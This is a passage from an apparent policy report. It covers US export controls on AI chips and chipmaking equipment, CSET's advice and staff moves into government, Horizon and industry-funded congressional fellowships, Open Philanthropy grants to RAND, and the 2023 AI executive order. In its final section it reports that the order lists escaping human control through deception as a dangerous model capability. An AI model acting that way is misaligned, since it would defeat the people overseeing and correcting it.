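| Design software | 1.5% | 96% | 3% | <1% | 0% | 0% | <1% |
| Chip design | 29.8% | 47% | 10% | 19% | 6% | 10% | 5% |
| Fab equipment | 14.9% | 44% | 29% | 2% | <1% | 23% | 1% |
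| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 10% | 22% | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 29% | 5% | 14% |

A chokepoint depends on whether a customer who loses one supplier can find another, not just on market share. Design software is a tiny part of the industry, but only American companies made tools that could fully design an advanced chip. The United States had the largest share of fabrication, but only three companies in the world could make the most advanced chips: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel. Since Intel mostly made its own designs, Nvidia and other American designers had to use factories abroad.

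Lithography was the tightest chokepoint. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which cost more than $100 million each. ASML and Nikon of Japan were the only suppliers of the next most advanced kind, argon fluoride immersion machines. Khan (2019) explained in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* that without these machines and other advanced foreign equipment, China would eventually be able to make only chips of the 90-nanometer (nm) generation or older. Smaller numbers mean newer generations, and the best AI chips were typically at 16 nm or below.

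Equipment is also easier to control than software, because a Chinese company can pirate a design program but not a machine that fills a room and needs the manufacturer's staff to install it.

### What CSET's researchers recommended

In that first paper, Khan suggested that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands jointly control exports of lithography machines. The machines were already on the American control list, but officials often granted licenses, so he proposed "presumptive denial", under which they would normally refuse them. He warned that companies would lose sales, that China could retaliate, and that manufacturers might move to countries without controls. The National Security Commission on AI had called for similar controls a month earlier.

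Two months later, Carrick Flynn, a former assistant director of GovAI, argued in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the United States should restrict chipmaking equipment before AI chips. He called the chips "not yet a promising target" because China would respond by making its own if it could still buy the equipment. China had already used its own processors in the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer after the United States stopped Intel from supplying them, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years. Flynn also opposed new controls on general AI software, which researchers share freely online.

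Khan's policy brief of January 2021 was much more detailed, and it compared options for which generations of equipment to restrict. A stricter cutoff would hold China further back but reduce equipment makers' sales more. With a cutoff at 45 nm, the chips China could still make would be about 25 times as costly to use as 5 nm chips, but the controls would cover a Chinese equipment market projected to be worth $9.6 billion in 2021. With a cutoff at 16 nm, China's chips would be only five times as costly to use, and the controls would cover a market of $1.1 billion. Khan thought a cutoff at 28 or 16 nm would stay effective for longer than one at 45 nm.

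He was far more lenient about the chips themselves. He wanted to deny them to the Chinese state, supercomputing centers, human rights violators and anyone working with the military, but broadly allow civilian sales. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, and losing that market "could severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry."

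One part of the brief resembled Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding CSET. Khan proposed that sellers report who bought AI chips in countries of concern and how many they bought. The United States and its allies could then deny chips to developers whose unsafe practices might start a race to the bottom. He also wanted cloud companies to vet large customers, since a Chinese company could otherwise rent the chips it wasn't allowed to buy.

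### How the Chinese military bought AI chips

A policy of allowing civilian sales works only if officials can tell civilian buyers from military ones. For CSET's June 2022 report *Silicon Twist*, Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues searched 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies had published in 2020. They found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi. They found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips.

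Ninety-seven chips is a very small number, and public records leave out secret purchases, so the study is weak evidence of how much computing power the Chinese military had. It is more useful for understanding how the military got its chips, which it bought through intermediaries. None of the seven vendors in the study was on an American list of restricted buyers, and Fedasiuk and colleagues compared chasing such vendors to "whack-a-mole." Probably none of the 97 chips had needed a license.

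They recommended controls based on what a chip can do instead of who is buying it, and wanted allies to adopt them too. But they opposed an embargo on AI chips because they thought it would alienate partners and endanger the American chip industry. They admitted that the question of how to manage the military's access involved "too many unknown variables to answer confidently."

### The rules of October 7, 2022

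The Commerce Department issued its rules four months later. As set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a license for China if it passed two tests. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its processing score had to be at least 4,800, calculated as:

bits per operation × trillions of operations per second

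A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 8 × 600 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, scored 4,992 and met the data limit exactly. Because of the data test, the controls didn't cover chips for game consoles, which can be powerful but don't need to work with thousands of others in a data center.

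The rules also covered parts for Chinese supercomputers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defined as systems with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing power, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.) The rules also restricted the supply of more foreign-made goods to 28 Chinese organizations that were already on a restricted list. These included supercomputing centers, universities and the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii.

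The equipment controls covered factories that made advanced chips. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* gives the cutoffs as 16 nm or below for logic chips, which perform calculations, 18 nm or below for short-term memory, and 128 layers or more for long-term memory. Americans also needed a license to help these factories, even with equipment that contained nothing American.

Officials would deny most applications by default, but would decide case by case on equipment for factories in China owned by American or certain allied companies. The rules also applied to foreign companies. A foreign-made AI chip above the limits needed an American license if its maker had used certain American software or equipment, which every advanced factory needed.

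The stated reasons for the export controls were nuclear and other weapons design, military decision-making, and surveillance that violates human rights. AI was often mentioned as something that would strengthen China's military and police, but accidents and loss of control were not mentioned.

### How the rules compared with CSET's advice

| Subject | CSET's advice, 2019–2022 | October 2022 rules | Match? |
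|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Presume denial | Presumed denial | Yes |
| Cutoff for logic chips | 28 or 16 nm | 16 nm | Yes |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt existing American and allied ones, with conditions | Case-by-case review | Mostly |
| Repairs and expertise | Restrict technical data to prevent repairs | License needed for American support | Mostly |
| Test for restricting AI chips | Technical features (*Silicon Twist*) | Performance limits | Yes |
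| Civilian buyers of chips | Broadly allow sales | Presumed denial | No |
| Allies | Act together | The US acted alone | No |
| Cloud computing | Vet large customers | No restriction on renting chips | No |
| Unsafe AI developers | Track chips and cut off access if necessary | No provision | No |

The rules were closest to CSET's advice on equipment, the subject Khan had studied most. They also fit Flynn's warning about the order of the controls, since they restricted chips and equipment at the same time. CSIS defended the rules with the same argument, saying that blocking only Nvidia's sales would have handed its customers to Chinese competitors, but that the rules also limited those competitors' access to design software, foreign factories and equipment.

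The biggest departure from Khan's brief was the near-ban on selling the best AI chips to civilian buyers. CSIS attributes it to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which gives the armed forces access to the best commercial technology. American officials had tried blocking only military buyers in 2015, when they stopped Intel from selling its best processors to military supercomputing centers, but shell companies bought the chips instead. *Silicon Twist* opposed an embargo, but its findings supported this reasoning.

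The other serious departure was that the United States acted without its allies. Khan had warned that broad unilateral controls could send the American industry into decline. In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of more of their own equipment, and their rules took effect later that year. This was much closer to what Khan had wanted, although he had hoped the countries would cooperate from the start.

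### From CSET to the White House

Tarun Chhabra, whom CSET lists as a co-author of its 2020 paper on AI alliances, became senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC) in January 2021. Khan joined the NSC staff in April 2021 as a director working on the same subjects. Chhabra's documented tie to effective altruism is his work at CSET.

Matheny, who had been at the White House since March, left in July 2022 to run RAND. Commerce issued the rules three months later, though officials had probably been working on them for some time. Ben Buchanan, on loan to the government from Georgetown, worked in the White House science office and at the NSC before becoming special adviser on AI.

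These moves gave CSET's ideas a direct route into the White House, but they don't show who decided what, because the published rules don't list the individuals who drafted them. Commerce wrote and issued the rules, and officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy approved the changes for the 28 listed organizations. If Khan did help shape the policy, he either changed his mind about civilian chip sales or lost the argument.

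### Other explanations for the rules

Much of the policy existed before CSET wrote about it. In February 2015, four years before the center opened, the Commerce Department restricted sales to Chinese supercomputing centers because it believed their machines were used in "nuclear explosive activities." The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted the 2015 notice in its 2022 rules. In 2019, according to Khan, the Dutch government let ASML's license to ship EUV machines to China lapse.

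In 2020 the Trump administration required a license for any factory in the world that used American technology to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC complied, and Khan cited this as proof that the method worked. The 2022 rules applied the same legal method to advanced AI chips for anyone in China.

Other groups were also thinking about chokepoints. In January 2019, the month of CSET's founding, James Lewis of CSIS published a paper on China's attempt to become independent in semiconductors. Khan's first brief drew on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who had described how governments use control of international networks as a weapon. It also cited work by Jeffrey Ding and GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, so part of the intellectual background came from a group that Open Philanthropy funded.

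Senior officials had their own reasons for restricting chip exports. FedScoop reported that in June 2022 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of "keeping our advanced technologies out of the wrong hands." That September, at a summit organized by Schmidt's think tank, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. This went further than the commission's goal of a two-generation lead.

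CSET therefore probably did more to shape the equipment controls than to persuade the government to act. Officials who had already decided to slow China down still needed to know which machines mattered, where to set the cutoff and how to treat foreign-owned factories. CSET had published answers to these questions, and the person who wrote most of them was working at the NSC.

### Jacobin's charge and the replies

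The socialist magazine Jacobin attributed much more influence to CSET and its allies. *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) charged that longtermists were "key players" in the decision to impose the controls. It cited Schmidt's commission, Matheny's testimony and White House jobs, the papers by Khan and Flynn, and Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official who became a CSET fellow in February 2022. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), by the same writer, went further, claiming that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET.

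The first article is right about the jobs and the published advice, and a reader who knew only those facts could reasonably suspect that CSET had a large influence. Its reading of the rules is less convincing. It says a passage on supercomputers and nuclear weapons could have come straight from a CSET paper, but Commerce had been making that argument since 2015. It also doesn't address where the rules went against CSET's advice, above all on civilian chips. Those differences are hard to explain if CSET directed the policy.

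The article set off a discussion on the EA Forum, where effective altruists debate their work. One commenter rejected its claims that the controls had wrecked supply chains and already failed. He pointed out that China had only about a tenth of the chip market and that most factories had spare capacity. He also said that Schmidt was not a longtermist and had, if anything, sped up AI. But he agreed that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls and found the rising tension with China "fairly concerning." He thought that whether CSET's contribution was good probably depended on how likely one considered an AI catastrophe.

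Another commenter thought this excused the movement too easily. He argued that if people influenced by longtermism kept doing harm in the name of AI risk, that counted against longtermism even if they didn't use the label. Others replied that many people worry about AI for different reasons. The admission about CSET is notable because it came from a defender of the movement, but that defender offered no inside information to support it.

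### Changes to the controls since 2022

Nvidia quickly got around the 2022 limits by selling China the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly, so it met only one of the two criteria for requiring a license. Commerce closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data criterion. According to CSET, officials now consider a chip's total performance, its "performance density" and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. Limiting performance density, which is computing power relative to chip size, makes it harder to get around the rules by combining many smaller chips.

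In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a separate measure, the diffusion rule. It would have extended license requirements for AI chips to most of the world, with easy access for close allies and caps for most other countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. The 2022 and 2023 controls on China remained in force.

In April 2025, the Trump administration restricted exports to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, said this went too far and noted that it would cost Nvidia $5.5 billion (ITIF 2025). The administration reversed the decision that summer. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent of the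 proceeds. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications for chips of that class case by case in January 2026.

Some in Congress wanted stricter controls. McFaul and Bresnick reported in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee would discuss a package of bills on chips, equipment and AI technology on April 22, 2026. They described these bills as a few of the dozens of related proposals. According to CSET, one bipartisan bill would expand the equipment controls and press allies to match them.

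The arguments have changed as well. CNAS (2026) points out that factories can't make enough AI chips for everyone, so each one that goes to China is one fewer for American companies and allies. Khan had feared in 2021 that American companies would suffer without their Chinese customers. With chips this scarce, those companies can sell their chips elsewhere, at least for now.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

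The controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to get the computing power they want. In Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* (June 2026), CSET's Sam Bresnick called chip shortages the most significant threat to China's AI ambitions. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* describes China's production of AI chips as "severely constrained" and at least a generation behind. Both argue for strict controls. But Chinese companies keep going to great lengths to use American chips, which would be hard to explain if Chinese ones were good enough.

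Chinese companies have several ways to get access to American chips. Bresnick notes that ByteDance and Alibaba train models on them in data centers in other countries, much as Khan had warned when he proposed vetting cloud customers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China that September, some through universities and others through Southeast Asia. CSET researchers who have studied how to check where exported chips end up favor measuring how long a chip takes to answer a signal, which shows the farthest away it could be, along with a few physical inspections.

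Procurement records show that the Chinese military requested restricted Nvidia chips, but not whether the chips were delivered. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) used more than 3,800 procurement records to trace a network of 374 companies. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that military units and academies asked for specific models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and that nearly half of these requests were for two restricted Nvidia chips.

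ITIF argues that the controls have backfired by speeding up China's efforts to build its own industry. CSET's analysis of 2025 data offers some support for this, showing that Chinese toolmakers steadily gained market share in deposition, etching and several other kinds of equipment. Lithography remained one of their weakest areas, much as Khan had predicted. But China was already subsidizing its chip industry by about $15 billion a year before the 2022 rules, so some of these gains would have come anyway.

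Chinese AI models have also continued to improve quickly. In early 2025 DeepSeek released a leading model trained on Nvidia chips, which showed both how capable Chinese developers were and how much they still depended on American hardware. The controls have probably limited the number of large models that Chinese companies can train and run more than the quality of their best ones.

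## Paying for staff inside government

While Ben Buchanan worked at the White House, Georgetown University kept paying his salary. A nonprofit can also pay someone to work in a senator's office. Both arrangements are legal, but agencies and Congress have different rules for them, and critics often conflate the two.

### Lending people to agencies

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) at first applied only to state and local governments, as the American Bar Association explains, but it now also covers universities and nonprofits. Private companies can't use it, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges*.

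The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, sets out the rules in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. An agency and the employer lending it a staff member sign an agreement for up to two years, which the agency can extend by another two. The employee must already have worked for that employer for at least 90 days, and the loan ends at once if they leave the employer. Some borrowed staff take a temporary federal appointment, while others go "on detail" and remain their original employer's employees for most purposes. The two sides negotiate whether the agency covers all, some or none of the cost, and OPM advises that whichever side benefits more should usually pay more.

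Borrowed employees must follow federal ethics law, which bars them from matters in which they, their immediate family or an organization they are connected with has a financial interest. The Office of Government Ethics also amended its standards of conduct to make clear that all of them apply to people on detail (Cusick, 2006, *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary*). These rules work better for a professor who might steer a research contract to their university than for someone on loan from a think tank whose donor wants a certain regulation. The think tank may have no financial interest in the regulation, and OPM's summary of the law doesn't mention donors to the lending organization.

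### Fellows in Congress

OPM's rules cover federal agencies, while Congress has its own rules for people paid by outside sources. The Senate bans private subsidies for official work but allows fellowships that mainly educate the fellow. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, fellows funded primarily by a single company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. The supervising senator must publicly report who pays the fellow and how much.

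The House also tells its members not to give fellows work that benefits their sponsor. But the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found in *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* that the House doesn't require anyone to disclose the sponsor.

The Senate's guidance doesn't define "interest". A company's interest is usually financial, but a foundation can care a great deal about an AI bill without standing to profit from it. Much of the argument over AI fellows is about whether a non-financial interest should count.

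### The Horizon Institute for Public Service

Remco Zwetsloot got the idea for a fellowship program while hiring for CSET in 2019. Many applicants knew the technology very well but had never worked in policy, he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He wanted to send the technical applicants to a policy training program but found very few.

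In 2022 he co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service to fill that gap. Open Philanthropy, which knew him through CSET, incubated the project because he had never run a nonprofit and didn't yet have a legal entity. It also provided almost $3 million for the first class of fellows.

Later funding is harder to add up. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. But Cause IQ, which compiles data on nonprofits, shows only $3.9 million in contributions from all donors for 2023, so Horizon may have recorded much of the grant in another year.

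In 2024 Horizon received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both organizations manage donor-advised funds, and the records don't identify the original donors.

Fellows chosen for 2027 will train part-time and remotely from January to March, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). They will learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, and will finish with a weekend in Washington. In April and May they will decide which offices and think tanks to approach. Horizon will make introductions and help them prepare for interviews, but the host must also agree to the placement.

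Horizon pays the fellows once they start, and the host directs their work. The 2026 class gets $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, plus $15,000 toward health care, according to Opportunity Desk (2025). Zwetsloot said he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job notice *Senior Program Associate*, Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows by 2026 and was preparing another 35, its largest class so far. Horizon says every fellow has found a host. In Congress, the Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. Others have gone to the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments, and think tanks ranging from RAND to the conservative Heritage Foundation. Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, who became President Trump's science adviser in 2025,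 as a Horizon board member.

When Horizon had placed a little over 50 fellows, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reported that everyone who had finished was still in policy or public service. Horizon's 2026 notice says "a large majority" stay in the field. Founders Pledge, which recommends that its members donate to Horizon, thought it was too early to judge the program's effect on careers. Retention rates don't measure that effect, because Horizon deliberately picks people who want to work in government.

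### What Politico found

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought the program to wide attention. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was then relying on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead his work on AI legislation, and each of the three senators had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licenses for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

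Tim Stretton of POGO told Politico that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has a policy interest, or draft bills their backers might profit from. He said the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress to write the rules for AI, and called this "a conflict of interest." David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected more to the lack of openness. He thought paying the fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their connection to Open Philanthropy.

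Zwetsloot replied that the program did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or send fellows to particular offices. He didn't say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even while incubating the program. He called the idea that Open Philanthropy or its grantees were acting for financial gain "misguided".

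Stretton goes too far in describing the fellows as the industry's staff. Their salaries came from a nonprofit whose main early funder was Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's donors had invested in Anthropic, but the company didn't pay or choose the fellows. His objection is stronger when applied to Open Philanthropy itself, which wanted the government to act on catastrophic risks from AI and had paid for people to work in the offices that were writing AI bills. Read broadly, the Senate's rule might forbid this even if nobody stood to profit. But the same reading could stop a scientific society's fellow from working on research funding, which would rule out much of what congressional fellows do.

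An August 2022 document found by Politico also qualifies the claim about screening. In it, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interests in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, but that the program valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. Someone who cares about catastrophic risk is still more likely than the average engineer to think that Congress should do something about it.

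Horizon has since recruited more widely, including through universities such as Binghamton. The effective altruism movement's opportunities board still listed the 2026 Horizon Fellowship under global catastrophic risks.

There is little evidence of what fellows achieved. The Heinrich and Rounds fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. But Young's office said its fellow mainly worked on biotechnology, and the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Zwetsloot's own example of a success was a fellow who helped run the government's free COVID test and mask program.

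The Washington Examiner later found two fellows whose Horizon profiles mention export controls. One supported the controls while at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that writes them. The Examiner also noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow before introducing a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Fellows did work on subjects that mattered to the program's main funder, but none of this shows that a fellow changed a policy.

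### Fellowships that industry pays for

Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other groups pay for fellows in Congress too. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) lists fellows going back to 1973, and the engineers' association IEEE-USA has sent them since 1974. Some of the older programs have clearer conflicts of interest than anything Politico found at Horizon, as shown by four of the cases in POGO's 2016 investigation and its follow-up, *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*.

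| Sponsor | Fellow's annual pay | Where the fellow worked | Overlap with the sponsor's interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-USA | $120,000 | Senator Harry Reid's office, from 2001 | Worked on an energy bill close to the group's policy positions |
| Sandia National Laboratories | $124,000 | Senate energy committee, 2015–2016 | Worked on a bill affecting the national laboratories |
| American Nuclear Society | $60,000 | Senate energy committee, 2016 | Worked on a bill with nuclear provisions that the society had lobbied for |
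| UT-Battelle, which runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory | $168,000 | Senator Lamar Alexander's office | Alexander led the subcommittee that funds Oak Ridge and won the laboratories an exemption from a spending law |

POGO doesn't say that these sponsors deliberately used fellows to rewrite bills, and it couldn't always tell which parts of a bill a fellow had worked on. But Oak Ridge's contractor had a large, direct financial interest in the subcommittee's decisions and had kept at least one fellow in Alexander's office every year since 2006.

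The Senate didn't enforce its disclosure rule well. AAAS's directory lists 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018, but only 30 percent of those fellows had filed both required forms. Even a complete form may not reveal much, because a fellowship program doesn't have to report its own funders. One group correctly named itself as its fellows' sponsor, but the forms didn't show that its backers included Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute. A senator could likewise write "Horizon" on the form without mentioning Open Philanthropy, which is close to what Skaggs was complaining about.

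Technology companies also helped pay for AI fellows in 2023. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) reported that AAAS had placed six scientists in the Senate to advise on AI, some of whom had worked for Microsoft, Meta or Google. Two of them went to the offices of Heinrich and Rounds, which also had Horizon fellows. Politico also covered the program, in Bordelon's *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023). AAAS said Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the money, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*.

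All five companies could gain or lose from AI laws, so their commercial interest was much more direct than Open Philanthropy's. But they supplied only about a third of the program's money, whereas Open Philanthropy had paid for Horizon's entire first class. Horizon is also larger than some of its peers, such as TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices. TechCongress announced 15 fellows for 2026 in *Where They're Serving*, fewer than half as many as Horizon was training, though Horizon also places fellows in agencies and think tanks.

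POGO itself sends fellows to Congress and has stricter rules for them than Congress does. It publishes each fellow's stipend and supervising office, bars fellows from work that would benefit POGO, and limits its contact with them to employment matters. These rules would suit Horizon, but someone would have to decide what counts as a benefit to a donor whose aim is better AI policy.

### The Buchanan records

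In April 2026, the Washington Examiner published details from records it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The records show that Matheny, by then at the White House, used the IPA to hire Buchanan, who ran CSET's CyberAI project, to help with AI policy. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

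The Examiner presented this as a possible conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's money, one of its donors had invested in Anthropic, and Buchanan worked on chip export controls, which Anthropic later supported. Buchanan answered that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had reported only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts.

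Georgetown paid Buchanan, but the government reimbursed the university. The reimbursement refutes the simplest charge, that a donor was paying a White House official. Without it, the university and its funders would have been giving the White House a free adviser. In this respect, Buchanan's case is easier to defend than that of a Horizon fellow, whose salary comes from Horizon.

The funding doesn't show how Buchanan got the job or whether he remained loyal to his old employer. Matheny hired a former colleague from a center that depended on one funder, and he may not have looked far beyond people he knew. Under OPM's rules, borrowed employees should be able to return to the same job or a similar one, which could make them reluctant to upset its funders. But Buchanan said he was on leave from a Georgetown professorship, so he had more than a CSET job to go back to. Nothing in the published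 records shows Open Philanthropy or CSET telling him what to do. The Examiner itself acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

### Senator Cruz's letters

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had made a broader accusation in July 2024. He wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation (NSF), and the departments of Commerce and Transportation, asking whether outside groups were paying for the staff who carried out Biden's executive order on AI.

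In his letter to the NSF, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) posted, Cruz pointed to a White House announcement that agencies had finished all the tasks due within 180 days but had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. He wanted to know who had done the work and suggested that it might have been staff on loan. This was a guess, and he also mentioned other explanations, such as giving existing employees extra duties.

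Cruz also cited a *New York Post* report that Dustin Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and the departments of Defense and Commerce. From this and an earlier report about Eric Schmidt, he concluded that large AI companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of the letters, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, referred to "Big Tech AI employees". But companies can't lend their staff under the IPA, and Moskovitz's grants aren't payments from Facebook, where he made his fortune.

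Borrowed staff were not always free to the government, although Cruz implied they were. He noted in his own letter that the NSF had asked Congress for money to help support 1,630 IPA positions. With that many positions, such loans also seem to be routine, at least at a science agency.

Cruz was right, however, that outsiders have trouble learning about these loans. Agencies don't have to report them to OPM, so nobody can look up how many AI advisers are on loan or who pays them. Cruz asked the NSF for a list of everyone working there under the IPA or similar programs, with their duties and a copy of each written agreement. OPM says these agreements should state how the two sides share the cost. The Examiner had to file a public records request to learn the terms of Buchanan's loan.

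## Funding RAND and the 2023 AI executive order

CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, became president and chief executive of the RAND Corporation in July 2022, according to U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). His move meant that Open Philanthropy could fund similar work at an institution that officials had used for decades, instead of founding another think tank.

RAND was far larger than CSET. It employed 2,396 people in 2023, according to Southern California News Group's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce*, while CSET had 63 full-time staff. RAND also managed four federally funded research centers on national and homeland security, so it was already known to the Pentagon.

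### Gifts for Matheny to spend

The first gift came in April 2023, nine months after Matheny arrived. He used the $5.5 million to start a technology policy training program and a fund for research that policymakers need, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. The largest gift followed that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records the latest gift with a known date.

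| Date | Amount | What Matheny spent it on | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training program, research fund | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Both of these, RAND's graduate school, a new China research center | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program, research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
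| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| **Total** | **$27 million** | | |

Open Philanthropy gave all of this money "at the discretion" of RAND's president, Matheny, which meant he formally decided which parts of RAND would get it. He had already chosen by the time the notices appeared, so Open Philanthropy knew roughly what it was supporting. It counted every gift as funding for work on potential risks from advanced AI, even though some of the money went to a graduate school and to China studies.

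Open Philanthropy cited Matheny as its reason for funding RAND. It had been impressed with his work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House, and thought RAND was well placed to use the money. In 2019 it had worried that CSET depended too heavily on him. Its funding of RAND relied on him even more directly, though RAND would survive his departure.

Matheny's tie to effective altruism is also clearer than the 2019 grant page suggested. He told an effective altruism forum in 2017 that government jobs were low-hanging fruit that "we should be picking as effective altruists," according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*. He said that even fairly junior officials could have great influence. People could also influence government from outside, he said, as contractors or think tank experts; RAND is both a contractor and a think tank.

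A former Defense Department official, whom Fox News did not name, said Matheny had since carried out this plan by placing people who shared his fears about AI. A RAND spokesperson replied that Matheny considered a wide range of views essential and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service. The training program is consistent with both accounts. The speech is good evidence of what Matheny hoped for in 2017, but it doesn't show whom RAND trained or hired.

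### What Biden ordered

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) printed it two days later. Section 4 contains its main provisions on catastrophic risk, which concern "dual-use foundation models". These are models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

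The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale, and escaping human control through deception. The October 2022 chip rules had no counterpart to the last example.

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make companies report on these models, using the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. A company that was developing such a model, or planned to, had to tell the government about:

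- its training activities, and how it protected them from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the company had done in response.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

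Until Commerce set its own limits, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to any cluster in a single data center with fast connections and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to train a model at the threshold. Real training runs are less efficient, and at 40 percent of the maximum it would take about 29 days.

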